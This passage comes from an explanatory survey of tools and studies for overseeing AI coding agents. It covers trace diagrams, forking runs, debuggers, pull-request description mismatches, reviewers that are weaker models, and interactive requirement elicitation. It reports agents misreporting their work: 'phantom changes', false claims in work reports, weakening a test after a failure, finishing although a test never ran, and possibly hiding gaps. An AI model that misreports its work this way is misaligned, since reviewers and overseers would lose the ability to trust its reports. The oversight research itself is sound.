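A map also has to stay recognisable if people are going to learn a project from it. Vibe-GUIDE doesn't save its map between sessions, so the model redraws it when a developer reopens the project and may choose different names and descriptions. Chou and colleagues haven't measured how much the division into modules varies. It could vary a lot in a large repository, because there are many reasonable ways to divide one into eight parts. A developer who returned after a week might then have to relearn the map before using it to judge the agent's work.

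## Inspecting and branching an agent's run: VibeTrace

A map like Vibe-GUIDE's shows the software after the agent's edits, but not the steps the agent took. For the team plan, neither the map nor the diff shows whether the agent asked about pricing, or which tests failed before they passed. That information is in the trajectory, which is usually far too long to read. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) present VibeTrace, a tool that turns the trajectory into a diagram and lets the user restart the run from any step. It works with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent.

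Yan and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents. The interviewees distrusted the agents' work summaries because they came without evidence. When a run went wrong, the interviewees could either let it continue and risk the agent building more code on the mistake, or start again and lose the good work. They also rarely saved their corrections, so they had to repeat them in later tasks.

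### Cards and linked steps

VibeTrace records a run as a sequence of events:

$$\tau = \{e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n\}, \qquad e_i = (a_i, s_i, o_i, t_i, r_i)$$

For each event, $a_i$ is the action, $s_i$ the state of the run at that point, $o_i$ the output, $t_i$ the time, and $r_i$ the state afterwards. The tool sorts actions into 12 types in seven categories:

| Category | Action types |
|---|---|
| Planning | Calling the language model |
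| Gathering information | Reading; searching |
| Changing code | Writing |
| Communication | Responding; asking for clarification; asking for permission |
| Skills | Choosing a skill; loading it |
| Execution | Running a terminal command; starting a subagent |
| Managing context | Compressing the history when it gets too long |

A skill is a file of instructions that the agent loads when a task requires it. A subagent is a helper that does the part of the job the main agent assigns to it.

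Each request gets its own tab, and each card in the tab covers one subtask or one subagent's work. On a card, arrows link the steps from the request to the result. Larger icons mark steps that took longer, and failed steps are red. The card also totals the time, tokens, cost and model calls. Clicking a step opens the matching part of the conversation.

One user had asked the agent to compare two ways of building a chat interface and present the results as a web page, but the page never appeared. The diagram had three red steps: a search limit that the agent got past, a terminal command that was too long, and a call to a tool the agent didn't have. The command was too long because the agent had no tool for writing files and had tried to put a whole document in one command. The user quickly found the errors from the red steps, but he learned their cause by clicking the last step, which contained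 a summary of the run and its errors. If the agent wrote that summary, he was relying on the kind of account that the interviewees distrusted.

### Comments, forks and outcome corrections

Users can give VibeTrace three kinds of feedback:

- **A comment** is a note on part of the run. VibeTrace uses it later when it writes skills.
- **A fork** restarts the run from an earlier step with a new instruction. The old branch stays visible beside the new one, so the user can compare them.
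- **An outcome correction** is feedback on the finished result.

The fork is the most distinctive of these. One participant asked for a web app that suggests meals, but the agent chose a visual style without consulting him. He forked the run just before the agent started building and told it to settle the design first. The agent kept the earlier discussion of features, asked him several questions about style, and built a version he liked better.

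For the team plan, the developer could fork just before the agent wrote the billing code and tell it to charge per team. The agent would keep everything it had learned about the project. But a fork abandons whatever came after the chosen step. If the agent made the pricing decision at step 40 of 400, it would also have to redo the invitation emails and the settings page, and the developer would have to review them again. In that case, an ordinary follow-up instruction might take less work.

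A study of an earlier tool, AGDebugger, shows how hard it can be to steer a run this way. The tool, described in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), saves the state of a team of agents before each message, so a user can edit an old message and continue from there. Eight participants had 30 minutes to steer a failed run to the right answer, with a list of its known errors. They rated the ability to go back 4.9 out of 5, but only two succeeded, both of whom had edited messages near the start of the run. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the success rate is out of date.

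Epperson and colleagues describe a problem that doesn't depend much on the quality of the model. Language models respond differently from one attempt to the next, so participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked. If an agent already succeeds at a task half the time, about half of all forks will succeed even when the new instruction is useless.

The other problem is that some actions can't be undone. A tool can restore old files, but it can't take back an invitation email the agent has already sent.

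There is little other evidence on branching. *RaivenTracks* (2026), which adds a branching history to chat-based chart-making, reports only a pilot with three researchers and no comparison group.

### How a correction becomes a skill

When the participant accepted the forked meal app, VibeTrace compared the two branches and wrote a skill called "front-end-design-alignment-before-build". For front-end tasks where the visual style isn't settled, the skill instructs the agent to confirm it with the user before building anything. In a later front-end project, the agent loaded the skill and asked the user about style before building.

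VibeTrace writes skills in three stages, each carried out by a language model:

1. The model rates the run and the feedback for reusability, informativeness and safety. Low ratings end the process.
2. It drafts changes to the collection of skills, which can create, revise, merge or remove a skill. Each draft covers when the skill applies, what the agent should do differently and how to proceed. It also records the run and feedback it came from.
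3. It scores each draft, and VibeTrace adopts the best ones.

The score of a draft $q$ is

$$\text{Score}(q) = \mathbb{I}\big(\mathbf{h}(q) \succeq \boldsymbol{\alpha}\big)\left(\prod_{m} \max\big(0, \rho_m(q)\big)\right)^{1/3}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}(q)$ holds the draft's predicted reusability and correctness. The term $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if both reach the minimum $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$, and 0 otherwise. The three values of $\rho_m(q)$, each between −1 and 1, are the predicted savings in tokens, time and tool calls. In the benchmark test described below, $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ was 0.5 for both reusability and correctness, and a draft needed a score of at least 0.1.

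Suppose the predicted savings are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The score is the cube root of their product, 0.006, or about 0.18, which is enough. If the last saving is −0.05 instead, because the skill needs a few more tool calls, the score is zero however good the skill is.

This is a poor rule for oversight, because many useful corrections make the agent do more work. "Test every access check with a removed member" adds a test and at least one tool call. VibeTrace would reject that skill unless the scoring model predicted that it would save more work later than it added. The design skill could pass because asking a few questions takes less work than rebuilding a page. But if nobody notices the access fault, leaving it in saves the agent time and harms customers.

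### The benchmark test

Yan and colleagues tested the skills on SWE-bench Verified. The agent, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, built up skills over 30 tasks. It then attempted 20 other tasks five times each with the skills frozen.

| Version | Pass rate | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 65% | 1.29 cents | 268 s |
| Skills from runs alone | 65% | 1.20 cents | 257 s |
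| Skills from runs and feedback | 68% | 1.09 cents | 229 s |

On 20 tasks, the gain from 65% to 68% is 0.6 of a task per run. Pass rates within each version typically varied by two to four percentage points between runs, so a three-point difference could easily be chance. The savings of about 15% in cost and time are larger, but they also come from one small set of tasks.

All the feedback in this test was automated. When the agent failed a training task, the benchmark's verifier triggered a fork with a fixed hint to look for the root cause more carefully and make a minimal fix. This was much more reliable than a person at catching failures, because the verifier checked every result. The developer of the team plan, for example, doesn't know that the access check is broken. But the hint was less informative than human feedback, since a person could have said what was wrong. The test therefore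 shows little about how well VibeTrace learns from people.

Other studies also suggest modest benefits from skills. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, Huang, Du and Lan (2026) wrote skills from the past sessions of 13 developers and tested them on other sessions by the same people. One language model played the developer and another scored the work. In the main comparison, the average score was 65.3 out of 100 without a skill, 67.6 with the developer's own skill, and 67.8 with a different developer's skill. A general skill drawn from everyone's sessions scored highest, at 68.4. Personal skills had a clear advantage only when the developer had at least six earlier sessions related to the new task, which was true for only 12 tasks. VibeTrace, by contrast, can write a skill after a single fork.

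*Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a comparison on 49 programming tasks in which skills changed agents' behavior but barely affected their pass rate.

An agent may also ignore a correction that is in its context. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) took corrections from real coding sessions and measured how often six models complied with them in later tasks. The models met 31.6% of the users' preferences without any reminder, 55.0% with all the rules written into their context, and 70.1% with explicit checks applied during the run. So the developer of the team plan would do better to turn the rule about removed members into an automated test than to rely on a sentence in a skill.

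### Answering questions about a run

To test the diagram itself, Yan and colleagues asked 20 people with experience using coding agents ten multiple-choice questions, each about an excerpt from a real run. The questions covered what the agent had done, where an error occurred, and what caused it. Each participant saw five excerpts as VibeTrace diagrams and five as OpenCode's ordinary logs.

| | VibeTrace | Ordinary logs |
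|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95% | 76% |
| Average time per question | 44.0 s | 99.7 s |

Both differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance. The diagram clearly made it easier to find things in a record. But the researchers wrote the questions, and some must have suited the format, since a failed step is easy to find when it is red. The excerpts also covered only parts of runs. The agent made about 38 tool calls on an average benchmark task, and a job like the team plan would need many more. None of the questions was about whether the agent's code was right.

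Eight expert users then used the full tool on two tasks, a report on the film industry and a web app that turns a picture into a bead pattern. They rated its usability at 85.9 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire. Several said setting it up was harder than using it, and the researchers have since simplified the installation. One participant said the tree structure "clearly lays out the task flow". Another liked being able to ask about the current state without stopping the agent.

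The experts typically began in the chat, used the overview to find the relevant part of the run, and then looked at the details. Some cared mainly about the result and left the intermediate steps to the agent. Cursor movements suggest that six of the eight spent most of their time in the diagram, but the researchers had asked them to explain what the agent was doing. Developers rarely monitor runs in ordinary work, so they would probably use the diagram much less. The study had no comparison group and didn't count the faults that participants caught or missed.

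### Breakpoints and commits: AgentStepper

VibeTrace lets the user go back after the agent makes a mistake, whereas a debugger can stop the agent beforehand. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) adapts the tools programmers use to pause ordinary software and examine it line by line. It can pause at a breakpoint before and after every model query and tool call. The user can then advance one event at a time, or edit the prompt, the model's reply, the tool call or its result before the run continues.

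The interface shows the run as two conversations side by side, one between the agent program and the language model and the other between the program and its tools. A model summarises each message in a sentence. After each tool call, AgentStepper commits any changed files to its own history, so the user can see how each step changed the code. For the team plan, this history would include the abandoned edits that the final diff leaves out.

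Hutter and Pradel gave 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates recorded runs to examine, half with AgentStepper and half with ordinary logs. Participants had to answer questions about one run and find a bug in each of two others.

| | AgentStepper | Ordinary logs |
|---|---|---|
| Score on questions about a run | 67% | 64% |
| Bugs found | 6 of 10 | 2 of 12 |
| Frustration (out of 7) | 2.4 | 5.4 |

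AgentStepper users understood the run barely better than the other participants but found more of the bugs. Hutter and Pradel call the difference in bugs found statistically significant, but each bug was found by three of the five AgentStepper users and one of the six others. With groups that small, a gap of this size in AgentStepper's favour would arise by chance about one time in five on either bug alone. The runs had already finished, so the study tested the display and the commit history, not the breakpoints or live editing.

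The bugs were in the agent programs, not in code that an agent had written for a user. In one bug that is still relevant to oversight, a tool reported that it had changed the code when it hadn't, which participants could discover from the commit history. A diagram that marks only reported failures in red would probably have shown this step as normal.

### Clearer traces and wrong answers: Magentic-UI

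Neither study required participants to decide whether to accept the agent's work. Microsoft researchers did ask participants to make this decision, using Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks on the web. Their paper, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), reports three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company.

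In the first study, participants used the existing interface, which lists the agent's steps with screenshots and summaries. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it, and only three of those participants noticed. Participants found the record too long and repetitive. Four wanted to return to a faulty step, change something and continue from there, which VibeTrace allows.

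The second study compared three shorter displays of finished runs. Participants did worst with a flowchart of the agent's steps, the display most like VibeTrace's diagram. They identified 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking is only rough, but participants' explanations are consistent with it. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable.

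For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the requirements and assumptions that linked each one to the relevant steps. Each participant judged four answers with the new interface and four with the old one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
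| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

The clearer display did not help participants catch more errors, but they could also redo the task in a browser, which probably narrowed any difference in accuracy. The display may have helped them work faster, although with only 12 participants the difference in time could be due to chance. It also made them more confident, most of all when they were wrong, but this increase in false confidence was barely statistically significant.

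The interface's green ticks may have made people too confident, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. They wrote the requirement labels by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Automated labels would have the same problem whenever they relied on the agent's account.

### Does understanding a run amount to judging the code?

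A person can follow every step of a run and still accept bad code. On the team plan, the agent tested its code and fixed what failed, so the last steps on the card would show no red. The bug with removed members is a logic error in one condition that nobody wrote a test for, and the diagram has no step for a missing test.

The record is more useful for the pricing decision. VibeTrace has a separate action type for clarifying questions, so a developer could see from the record, but not from the diff, that the agent never asked one before it wrote the billing code. The record can also show that an agent never ran the tests, or that it weakened a test after a failure.

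A suspicious run is therefore a better reason to doubt the code than a clean run is to trust it. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of an agent's changes contain a serious fault, and that the run looks clean for 80% of the faulty changes and 95% of the sound ones. Then the chance of a fault after a clean run is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 8.6\%$$

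Examining the whole run has lowered the developer's estimate of the risk only from 10% to 8.6%. A suspicious run would have raised it to about 31%. It therefore makes sense to look briefly for warning signs, perhaps in a short summary of the evidence, and to spend the rest of the time on the code and its behaviour. For the access check, that means running the half-hour test with a removed member.

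## Evidence drawn from the agent's record for reviewers

Most reviewers read the pull request's description, which is usually the agent's own account of its work, and will never open a diagram of the agent's run. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) measured how well these descriptions match the code in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents.

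### Descriptions that don't match the diff

Gong and colleagues gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

Here $s_s$ measures whether the description's length suits the size of the change, $s_f$ whether the kinds of file it mentions (tests, for example) changed, and $s_t$ whether its wording fits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch. A description that wrongly claims new tests can fall below that threshold even with perfect scores on the other two measures, which add up to only 0.6.

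By this measure, 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, had a serious mismatch. The true share is probably higher. Two of the researchers read 600 pull requests to check the score, and the published error rates imply that the score flagged only 23 of the 42 clearly misleading descriptions among them. The rate varied by agent, from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 descriptions that matched the code only partly or not at all. In 45.4% of these, the agent claimed work that wasn't in the diff, which they call "phantom changes". Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained little more than placeholder text.

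Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests and had 3.4% of them accepted. For the other four agents together, the acceptance rates work out to about 62% with a serious mismatch and 82% without. Some of Copilot's mismatched pull requests may be unfinished drafts. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for an empty diff, a description that seems too short for the change, and leftover text such as "I'm starting to work on it".

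Those checks take seconds and are worth doing, but they wouldn't help with the team plan. Suppose the agent writes that removed members lose access to documents and that it added access tests. The test files did change and the description's length and wording are normal, so it would score close to 1 even though its most important statement is false. Yang and colleagues compared individual claims with the agents' records and found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of work reports. They studied different agents and sessions, but the contrast suggests crude mismatches are a small part of the problem.

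### A summary with a source for each item

Estes and colleagues, at North Carolina State University, propose keeping the pull request and adding a short summary of the agent's trajectory. Each item links to the recorded steps it came from. The summary also separates the agent's claims, such as "I kept the existing access rules," from the results its tools returned, such as the output of a test command.

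To decide what belongs in the summary, Estes and colleagues started from earlier research on what reviewers need to know, and asked which of these needs a trajectory can meet when a diff can't. For the seven needs identified by Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018), in *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, the comparison might come out like this on the team plan:

| What the reviewer needs to know | Does the trajectory help? | What it could provide |
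|---|---|---|
| What other code the change affects | Directly | The agent's searches and the files it opened |
| Why the agent made the change | Partly | Its stated reasons, which may be wrong |
| Whether the reviewer has understood the change | Partly | The agent's explanations and the test output |
| Whether another solution would be better | Partly | Attempts the agent abandoned, but not ones it never considered |
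| Whether the change is necessary | Partly | The request, and any test that failed before the edit |
| Whether to split the change | Barely | The order of the edits, though the diff is more useful |
| Who has the expertise to review it | Not at all | Nothing about who at the company understands billing |

The evidence in the first row is the most promising because it depends least on what the agent says about its own work. If the agent changed the prices without ever opening the code that sends invoices, the reviewer knows to check that code first. The agent's stated reasons are less reliable, but the reviewer can still use them to see what it assumed.

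Estes and colleagues illustrate their proposal with ec2-metadata, a Python library that lets a program look up details of the Amazon cloud server it runs on, such as the availability zone ID, which identifies the server's location. Since version 2.9.1, the library has returned `None`, Python's empty value, when the lookup for this ID gets an HTTP 404 ("not found") response, according to Safety CLI's *ec2 metadata*.

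A reviewer could read a change like this in a minute or two, but the diff wouldn't show how the agent had checked it. Suppose the agent wrote a small script that imitates a 404 response and prints `None`. The script would print the same thing if the new code returned `None` for every error, including temporary failures the program should report. A summary that contained only "verified the 404 case" would hide this. If the summary linked to the script and its output, the reviewer could see that the agent had tried only one kind of error and ask for a test of another.

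Estes and colleagues judge the summary of an agent's run by five criteria adapted from a framework for writing instructions to agents: clarity, actionability, fidelity, efficiency and security. A shorter summary is more efficient but less faithful, since it leaves out more of the run. Security matters because a trajectory can contain passwords or customer data printed by a tool, which the summary could expose in a public pull request.

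A citation is also only as reliable as the record it cites. Under the definition in *reproducible agent trajectory*, a run is reproducible if replaying its edits gives exactly the committed files and rerunning its commands gives byte-identical output. Many accurately recorded runs would fail the second condition because test programs often print how long they took. The first condition is more practical to check, and meeting it would confirm that the record belongs to the code under review.

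### Who wrote the test and when it ran

Estes and colleagues want the summary to show whether each check was one of the project's own tests or a script the agent wrote. The project's older tests are independent of the agent, but they rarely cover new behaviour. For example, the company's existing access tests were written before it had teams, so they can't cover removed members. A reviewer who sees "142 tests passed" needs to know how many of those tests people wrote and whether any of them cover the new feature.

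An agent may run all the tests, pass them, and then make one more edit to tidy something up, so the test results don't cover the final code. Software can detect this without a language model by comparing the step at which each test ran with the step of the last edit.

In an invented summary for the team plan, part of the evidence might look like this:

| The agent's claim | What the record contains | Who wrote the check | Ran after the last edit? |
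|---|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | A pass at step 371 | People and the agent | No, the agent edited `documents/access.py` at step 384 |
| Existing customers keep their documents | A pass at step 371 | People | No |
| Removed members lose access | No check | Nobody | – |
| Teams pay per member | A choice at step 40, with no question to the developer | – | – |

The third row would be the most valuable, but it appears only because the agent's description made a claim about removed members. If the description hadn't mentioned them, a tool that checks each claim against the record would have had no claim about them to check.

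A diff may also include a test that never ran. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a run in which an agent had to fix Django, a framework for building websites. A database filter was supposed to accept only `True` and `False`. The agent added a condition that rejected anything "not in (True, False)", plus a test that the number 1 causes an error. But Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the filter still accepts it and the test would fail.

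The agent's own test would have exposed the mistake. The agent tried to run it, but the test program found no tests, and a later attempt failed because the command contained a forbidden type of file path. After one more failed attempt, the agent finished anyway. In the diff, a reviewer would see a sensible condition and a test for the right case, but the record shows that the test never ran.

### Giving the record to language-model reviewers

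Estes and colleagues haven't tested their summaries with reviewers. They plan to measure review time and whether reviewers' confidence matches the correctness of their decisions, and to repeat the experiment with language models as reviewers. They will have plenty of recorded runs to use, since Nebius' *Openhands Trajectories* (2025) alone contains 67,074.

The closest existing test is in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Three coding models attempted the same 113 programming tasks, producing 339 sets of changes with their trajectories. One of the three, GPT-5.6 Sol, then compared each set with a correct solution and wrote 882 comments on the differences. These comments served as the answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol also reviewed the changes through two review programs, without access to the correct solutions or the answer key, and the researchers counted how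 many of the 882 problems it found.

The most elaborate method they tried, the "evidence-linked map", resembles Estes and colleagues' proposal. Before looking at the code, the reviewing model turns the trajectory into a list of facts and questions, each citing the steps it came from. The list separates events from the model's interpretation of them. For each important question, the model also names a place in the code, an example that might break that code, and a check to run. The model then investigates these questions and makes a separate pass through the code.

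| What the reviewer received or did | Known problems found, on average |
|---|---|
| Diff and repository only | 23.0% |
| The full trajectory as well | 25.9% |
| Code first, then the trajectory to challenge its own conclusions | 27.1% |
| Its own selection of evidence from the trajectory | 27.8% |
| The request and the agent's messages, without tool results | 29.0% |
| Evidence-linked map | 30.4% |

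Showing reviewers the full trajectory helped only a little, and it made results slightly worse for code written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Reviewers opened only about 10% of the text, so most of it could not have helped them.

A coding agent's claim about its work can give a reviewer something specific to test. One task involved cattrs, a library that converts raw data into structured objects. Programmers can register their own conversion functions with the library, and the agent wrote in a message that its new feature would still use them. The reviewing model tested this by registering a function that always returns 999. The new feature returned 1, which showed that it had ignored the function.

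This may explain why the agent's messages alone did almost as well as the full map. Even a false claim is useful to a reviewer that tests it. But people who skim a summary usually don't test its claims, so human reviewers may still need the recorded results.

The map's advantage looks larger for the most serious problems, those that explained why a change failed its task's official tests. Reviewers found 40.4% of these with the map and 22.9% without the trajectory. But there were only 51 such problems, an average of 17 per coding model, so the gain is roughly three more problems in each comparison.

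Part of each of these gains may come from knowing what the code was supposed to do. The trajectory begins with the user's request, which reviewers who saw only the diff didn't receive. A fairer baseline would have included the request, since reviewers of real pull requests often have it.

Luo and colleagues also didn't measure how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong. The comment totals are somewhat reassuring, since reviewers with the map made 1,994 comments and those with only the diff made 1,945. Reviewers with the map therefore didn't find more problems just by commenting more. Their reviews cost more, typically $1.13 to $2.06 each instead of $0.36 to $0.56. They also missed some problems that reviewers found from the diff alone, so a summary should supplement the code rather than replace it.

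### When reviewers must accept or reject

Reviewers have to decide whether to accept a change, as well as find problems in it. Guo and colleagues studied that decision by asking when a weaker model can judge the work of a stronger coding agent. The weaker model's position is similar to that of a person who can't check everything the agent did. The six reviewers ranged from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, to GPT-4.1. Each had to accept a change, reject it or answer "uncertain", and in the main experiments the researchers took the majority of five votes.

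The main set contains 154 runs by GPT-5.4 on bug reports from ten Python projects. The projects' official tests, which neither the agent nor the reviewers could see, determined which changes were correct. By that standard, 101 were defective. This rate is much higher than one would expect from current agents, partly because the agent had at most 12 turns per task. The most common fault, in 76 of the defective changes, was an omission such as a missing condition or check.

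Guo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence:

- **Testimony** is anything the agent wrote or reported, including its summary and the test output from its own run.
- **Structured evidence** is material that a review tool has selected and organised, such as a list of requirements and possible gaps, without checking it independently.
- **Grounded evidence** comes from a check that the review tool ran itself.

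Estes and colleagues' summaries would contain testimony in this sense, even where they quote tool outputs faithfully, because the agent chose which checks to run. If it chose a weak test, the result is weak evidence even when the summary reports it accurately.

Omissions are particularly hard to see in a diff, because it contains only what the agent changed. In an early set of 32 runs, Llama-8B accepted all nine changes with real omissions when it saw only the diff. GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of omissions. Showing the full trajectory didn't give the best balance between catching bad changes and accepting good ones for any of the six reviewers, and one model, Qwen-32B, caught just 17% of omissions with it.

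Model reviewers caught far more omissions in code when the evidence named what was missing. The test used 15 correct solutions, each with one necessary branch deleted but still able to run. With structured evidence alone, GPT-4.1 caught 53% of the omissions and Llama-8B caught 7%. Both caught all of them when the evidence also named the missing piece. Adding an empty section in the same format didn't have this effect, so the improvement came from the information itself.

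So even a weak reviewer can recognise a gap once somebody has pointed it out. But the experiment used artificial cases in which the hint was always right, so it doesn't show what reviewers would do with a list of ten possible gaps if only one were real.

### The cost of rejecting good work

In the early set of 32 runs on real changes, structured evidence helped GPT-4.1 reject 91% of the defective changes, but the model also rejected 86% of the correct ones. The high catch rate alone doesn't show that the model could tell defective changes from correct ones, since a reviewer that rejected everything would catch every defect.

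On the other 122 runs, GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the defective changes (about 62) and 62% of the correct ones (about 20). Of the changes it rejected, 76% were defective, compared with 74% of all the changes in the set, so its rejections were almost useless as a sign of a defect.

The Django filter shows how this happens. The structured evidence for that change included an accurate warning that the condition might behave unexpectedly with 0 and 1, and Llama-8B rejected the change. But similar warnings appeared on correct changes, and Llama-8B also rejected about three quarters of them when given this kind of evidence.

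Reviewers can separate good changes from bad ones much better when they have grounded evidence. When Guo and colleagues showed language-model reviewers the results of the official tests, GPT-4.1 judged all 122 changes correctly, and Llama-8B caught 98% of the defects without rejecting any good changes. However, the same tests determined which changes counted as correct, so the reviewers had in effect been given the answer. Even so, Qwen-2.5-72B rejected 47% of the good changes, sometimes claiming that the tests had failed while quoting the line that reported a pass. It makes more sense to have ordinary software read a test result and act on it than to ask a language model what the result means.

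In practice, nobody has a hidden set of perfect tests for a new change. Guo and colleagues therefore built a review process that has to manage without them:

1. It rejects a submission that changes no code.
2. It rejects a change that introduces an error detectable without running the program, such as the use of an undefined name.
3. A language model writes a test from the bug report and the change. The process keeps the test only if it fails on the old code because the requested behaviour is missing. It then runs the test on the new code, accepts the change on a pass and rejects it on a failure.
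4. If none of this settles the matter, Llama-8B decides or answers "uncertain".

On 121 new runs, this process caught 76% of the defective changes but rejected 66% of the correct ones. If a better agent produced 100 changes, ten of them defective, the process would at those rates reject about eight of the defective changes and 59 of the 90 correct ones. Someone would have to review those 67 changes again, which would undo most of the saving in human effort. Only 36 of the 121 runs reached a decision in the first three steps, and 19 of the 21 wrong rejections came from Llama-8B in the last step.

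The generated tests were useful mainly when they failed. When a test failed on the new code, the change was incorrect 82% of the time. When a test passed, the change was correct only 30% of the time, close to the rate of about 26% for all changes in the set. A passing generated test therefore gave reviewers hardly any reason to trust the code, and Guo and colleagues advise against accepting a change on that basis.

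### Finding the missing item

The hard part is finding what is missing without a correct solution to compare against. In the artificial cases, the researchers knew what was missing because they had deleted it. Luo and colleagues also needed correct solutions to produce their answer key, but the developer of the team plan has only the one-line instruction and the agent's code.

Software can detect some omissions automatically. If the agent forgets to import a module, a tool can detect that the code refers to a name that doesn't exist. A missing branch leaves no such sign. Given automatically produced evidence of this kind, Guo and colleagues' reviewers caught only 27% of the omissions in which the code still ran. A language model can suggest other possible gaps, but many of its suggestions will concern things nobody asked for, which could again lead reviewers to reject good work.

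A generated test can show whether a suspected gap is real if it tests the right thing. For one Django bug, the generated test covered only part of the required behaviour, so a defective change passed. For another, the test required something that wasn't in the bug report, so even the project's official solution failed.

Requiring the test to fail on the old code helps much more with bug fixes, where the wrong behaviour already exists, than with new features. Before the agent builds the team plan, any test that mentions teams will fail because teams don't exist yet, whether or not it tests anything important.

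Reviewers can also ask the coding agent what it left out. When researchers deliberately introduced 24 omissions, agents' own reports revealed 19 of them. Asking takes so little effort that an interface could reasonably do it after every run. But an agent that never considered removed members can't report that it forgot them, and its answers are less reliable if it has any reason to hide a gap.

People find omissions differently. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) describes how reviewers build a mental picture of a pull request and compare it with the solution they expected. A developer who has worked on access rules before is likely to ask what happens when somebody leaves a team, because they have learned that such rules go wrong there. They can ask this without reading 6,000 lines, and the agent can then write a test and run it against a real database. This uses the person's time far better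 than asking them to confirm a list of things the agent already thought of. They can also ask such questions before there is any code to review.

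## Closed questions before any code is written: Scalable Interactive Oversight

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that has a language model ask the user short, closed questions and builds a detailed requirements document from the answers before an agent writes any code. The team, led from Fudan University, designed it for people who can't program. These users often can't write a full specification or check the finished code, but they can usually choose between clearly described options.

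Developers who plan a job with an agent also settle some questions early, but they have to work out for themselves what the plan should cover. In the Fudan method, a model lists the topics and the user only has to react to them.

### The requirement tree

The method works as follows:

1. The user describes what they want in a sentence or two.
2. A model splits the request into a tree with five main branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and security), user experience, and business rules. These divide into smaller topics until each "leaf" is small enough to settle in a short conversation.
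3. The agent goes to the first unfinished leaf, completing one branch before it starts the next.
4. It asks questions that the user can answer by choosing or ranking options. The user also states how sure they are, from 0 to 1. They can answer "don't care" if the topic doesn't concern them, or "don't know" if they don't understand the question.
5. The agent summarises the answers and adds them to a running record of the user's preferences.
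6. A model uses that record to revise the rest of the tree. It can add, remove or reword topics, but it leaves finished leaves alone.
7. When every leaf is finished, a model writes the requirements document from the summaries.

Suppose the founder of the company with the team plan, who can't read code, uses this method. A few of the leaves might go like this:

| Leaf | Question and options | Founder's answer | Change to the tree |
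|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations | Who may invite people: the owner, the owner and administrators, or any member? | Owner and administrators (0.9) | Adds a leaf on what else administrators may do |
| Leaving a team | When does a removed member lose access to team documents: at once, after 30 days, or when the team decides? | At once (1.0) | Removes a planned leaf on temporary access |
| Settings page | Which layout do you prefer: tabs or one long page? | Don't care | None |
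| Pricing | Does the company charge per team, per member, or by storage used? | Per team (0.8) | Removes a leaf on buying extra seats |

If the agent asked whether to use "soft deletion" for removed members, the founder would answer "don't know". The agent would then try again in plainer terms, perhaps by asking whether the company needs a record of past members.

The pricing answer replaces the coding agent's guess, and the answer about removed members puts the rule in writing, though the code may still break it.

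However, the agent might never ask about pricing. Its instructions let it decide without consulting the user when it is sure of the best choice, and the coding agent that picked per-member pricing may have been sure too.

### Scoring a document against a hidden intention

Zhou and colleagues tested the method with the "sandwich" protocol from earlier AI safety research. A capable model sits between a non-expert, who knows what they want but can't do or check the work unaided, and an expert, who can judge it. The non-expert steers the model using the oversight method. The expert takes no part until the end, then judges how closely the result matches what the non-expert wanted. A good method should bring the non-expert's result close to what expert supervision would achieve.

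The experiment needed a known right answer, so the researchers started from real websites. For each of 37 test cases, a language model wrote a requirements document describing an existing site, and this hidden document stood for what the user wanted. The user began with only a vague request, such as for a recipe-sharing platform. The alignment score is the share of the hidden requirements that appear in the document the method produces:

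$$\text{Alignment score}(D^*) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r_i \in R} \mathbb{I}[r_i \text{ satisfied in } D^*]$$

Here $D^*$ is the generated document, $R$ is the list of hidden requirements, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the document meets a requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The judge's instructions also allowed half a point for a requirement that the document mentioned but described poorly.

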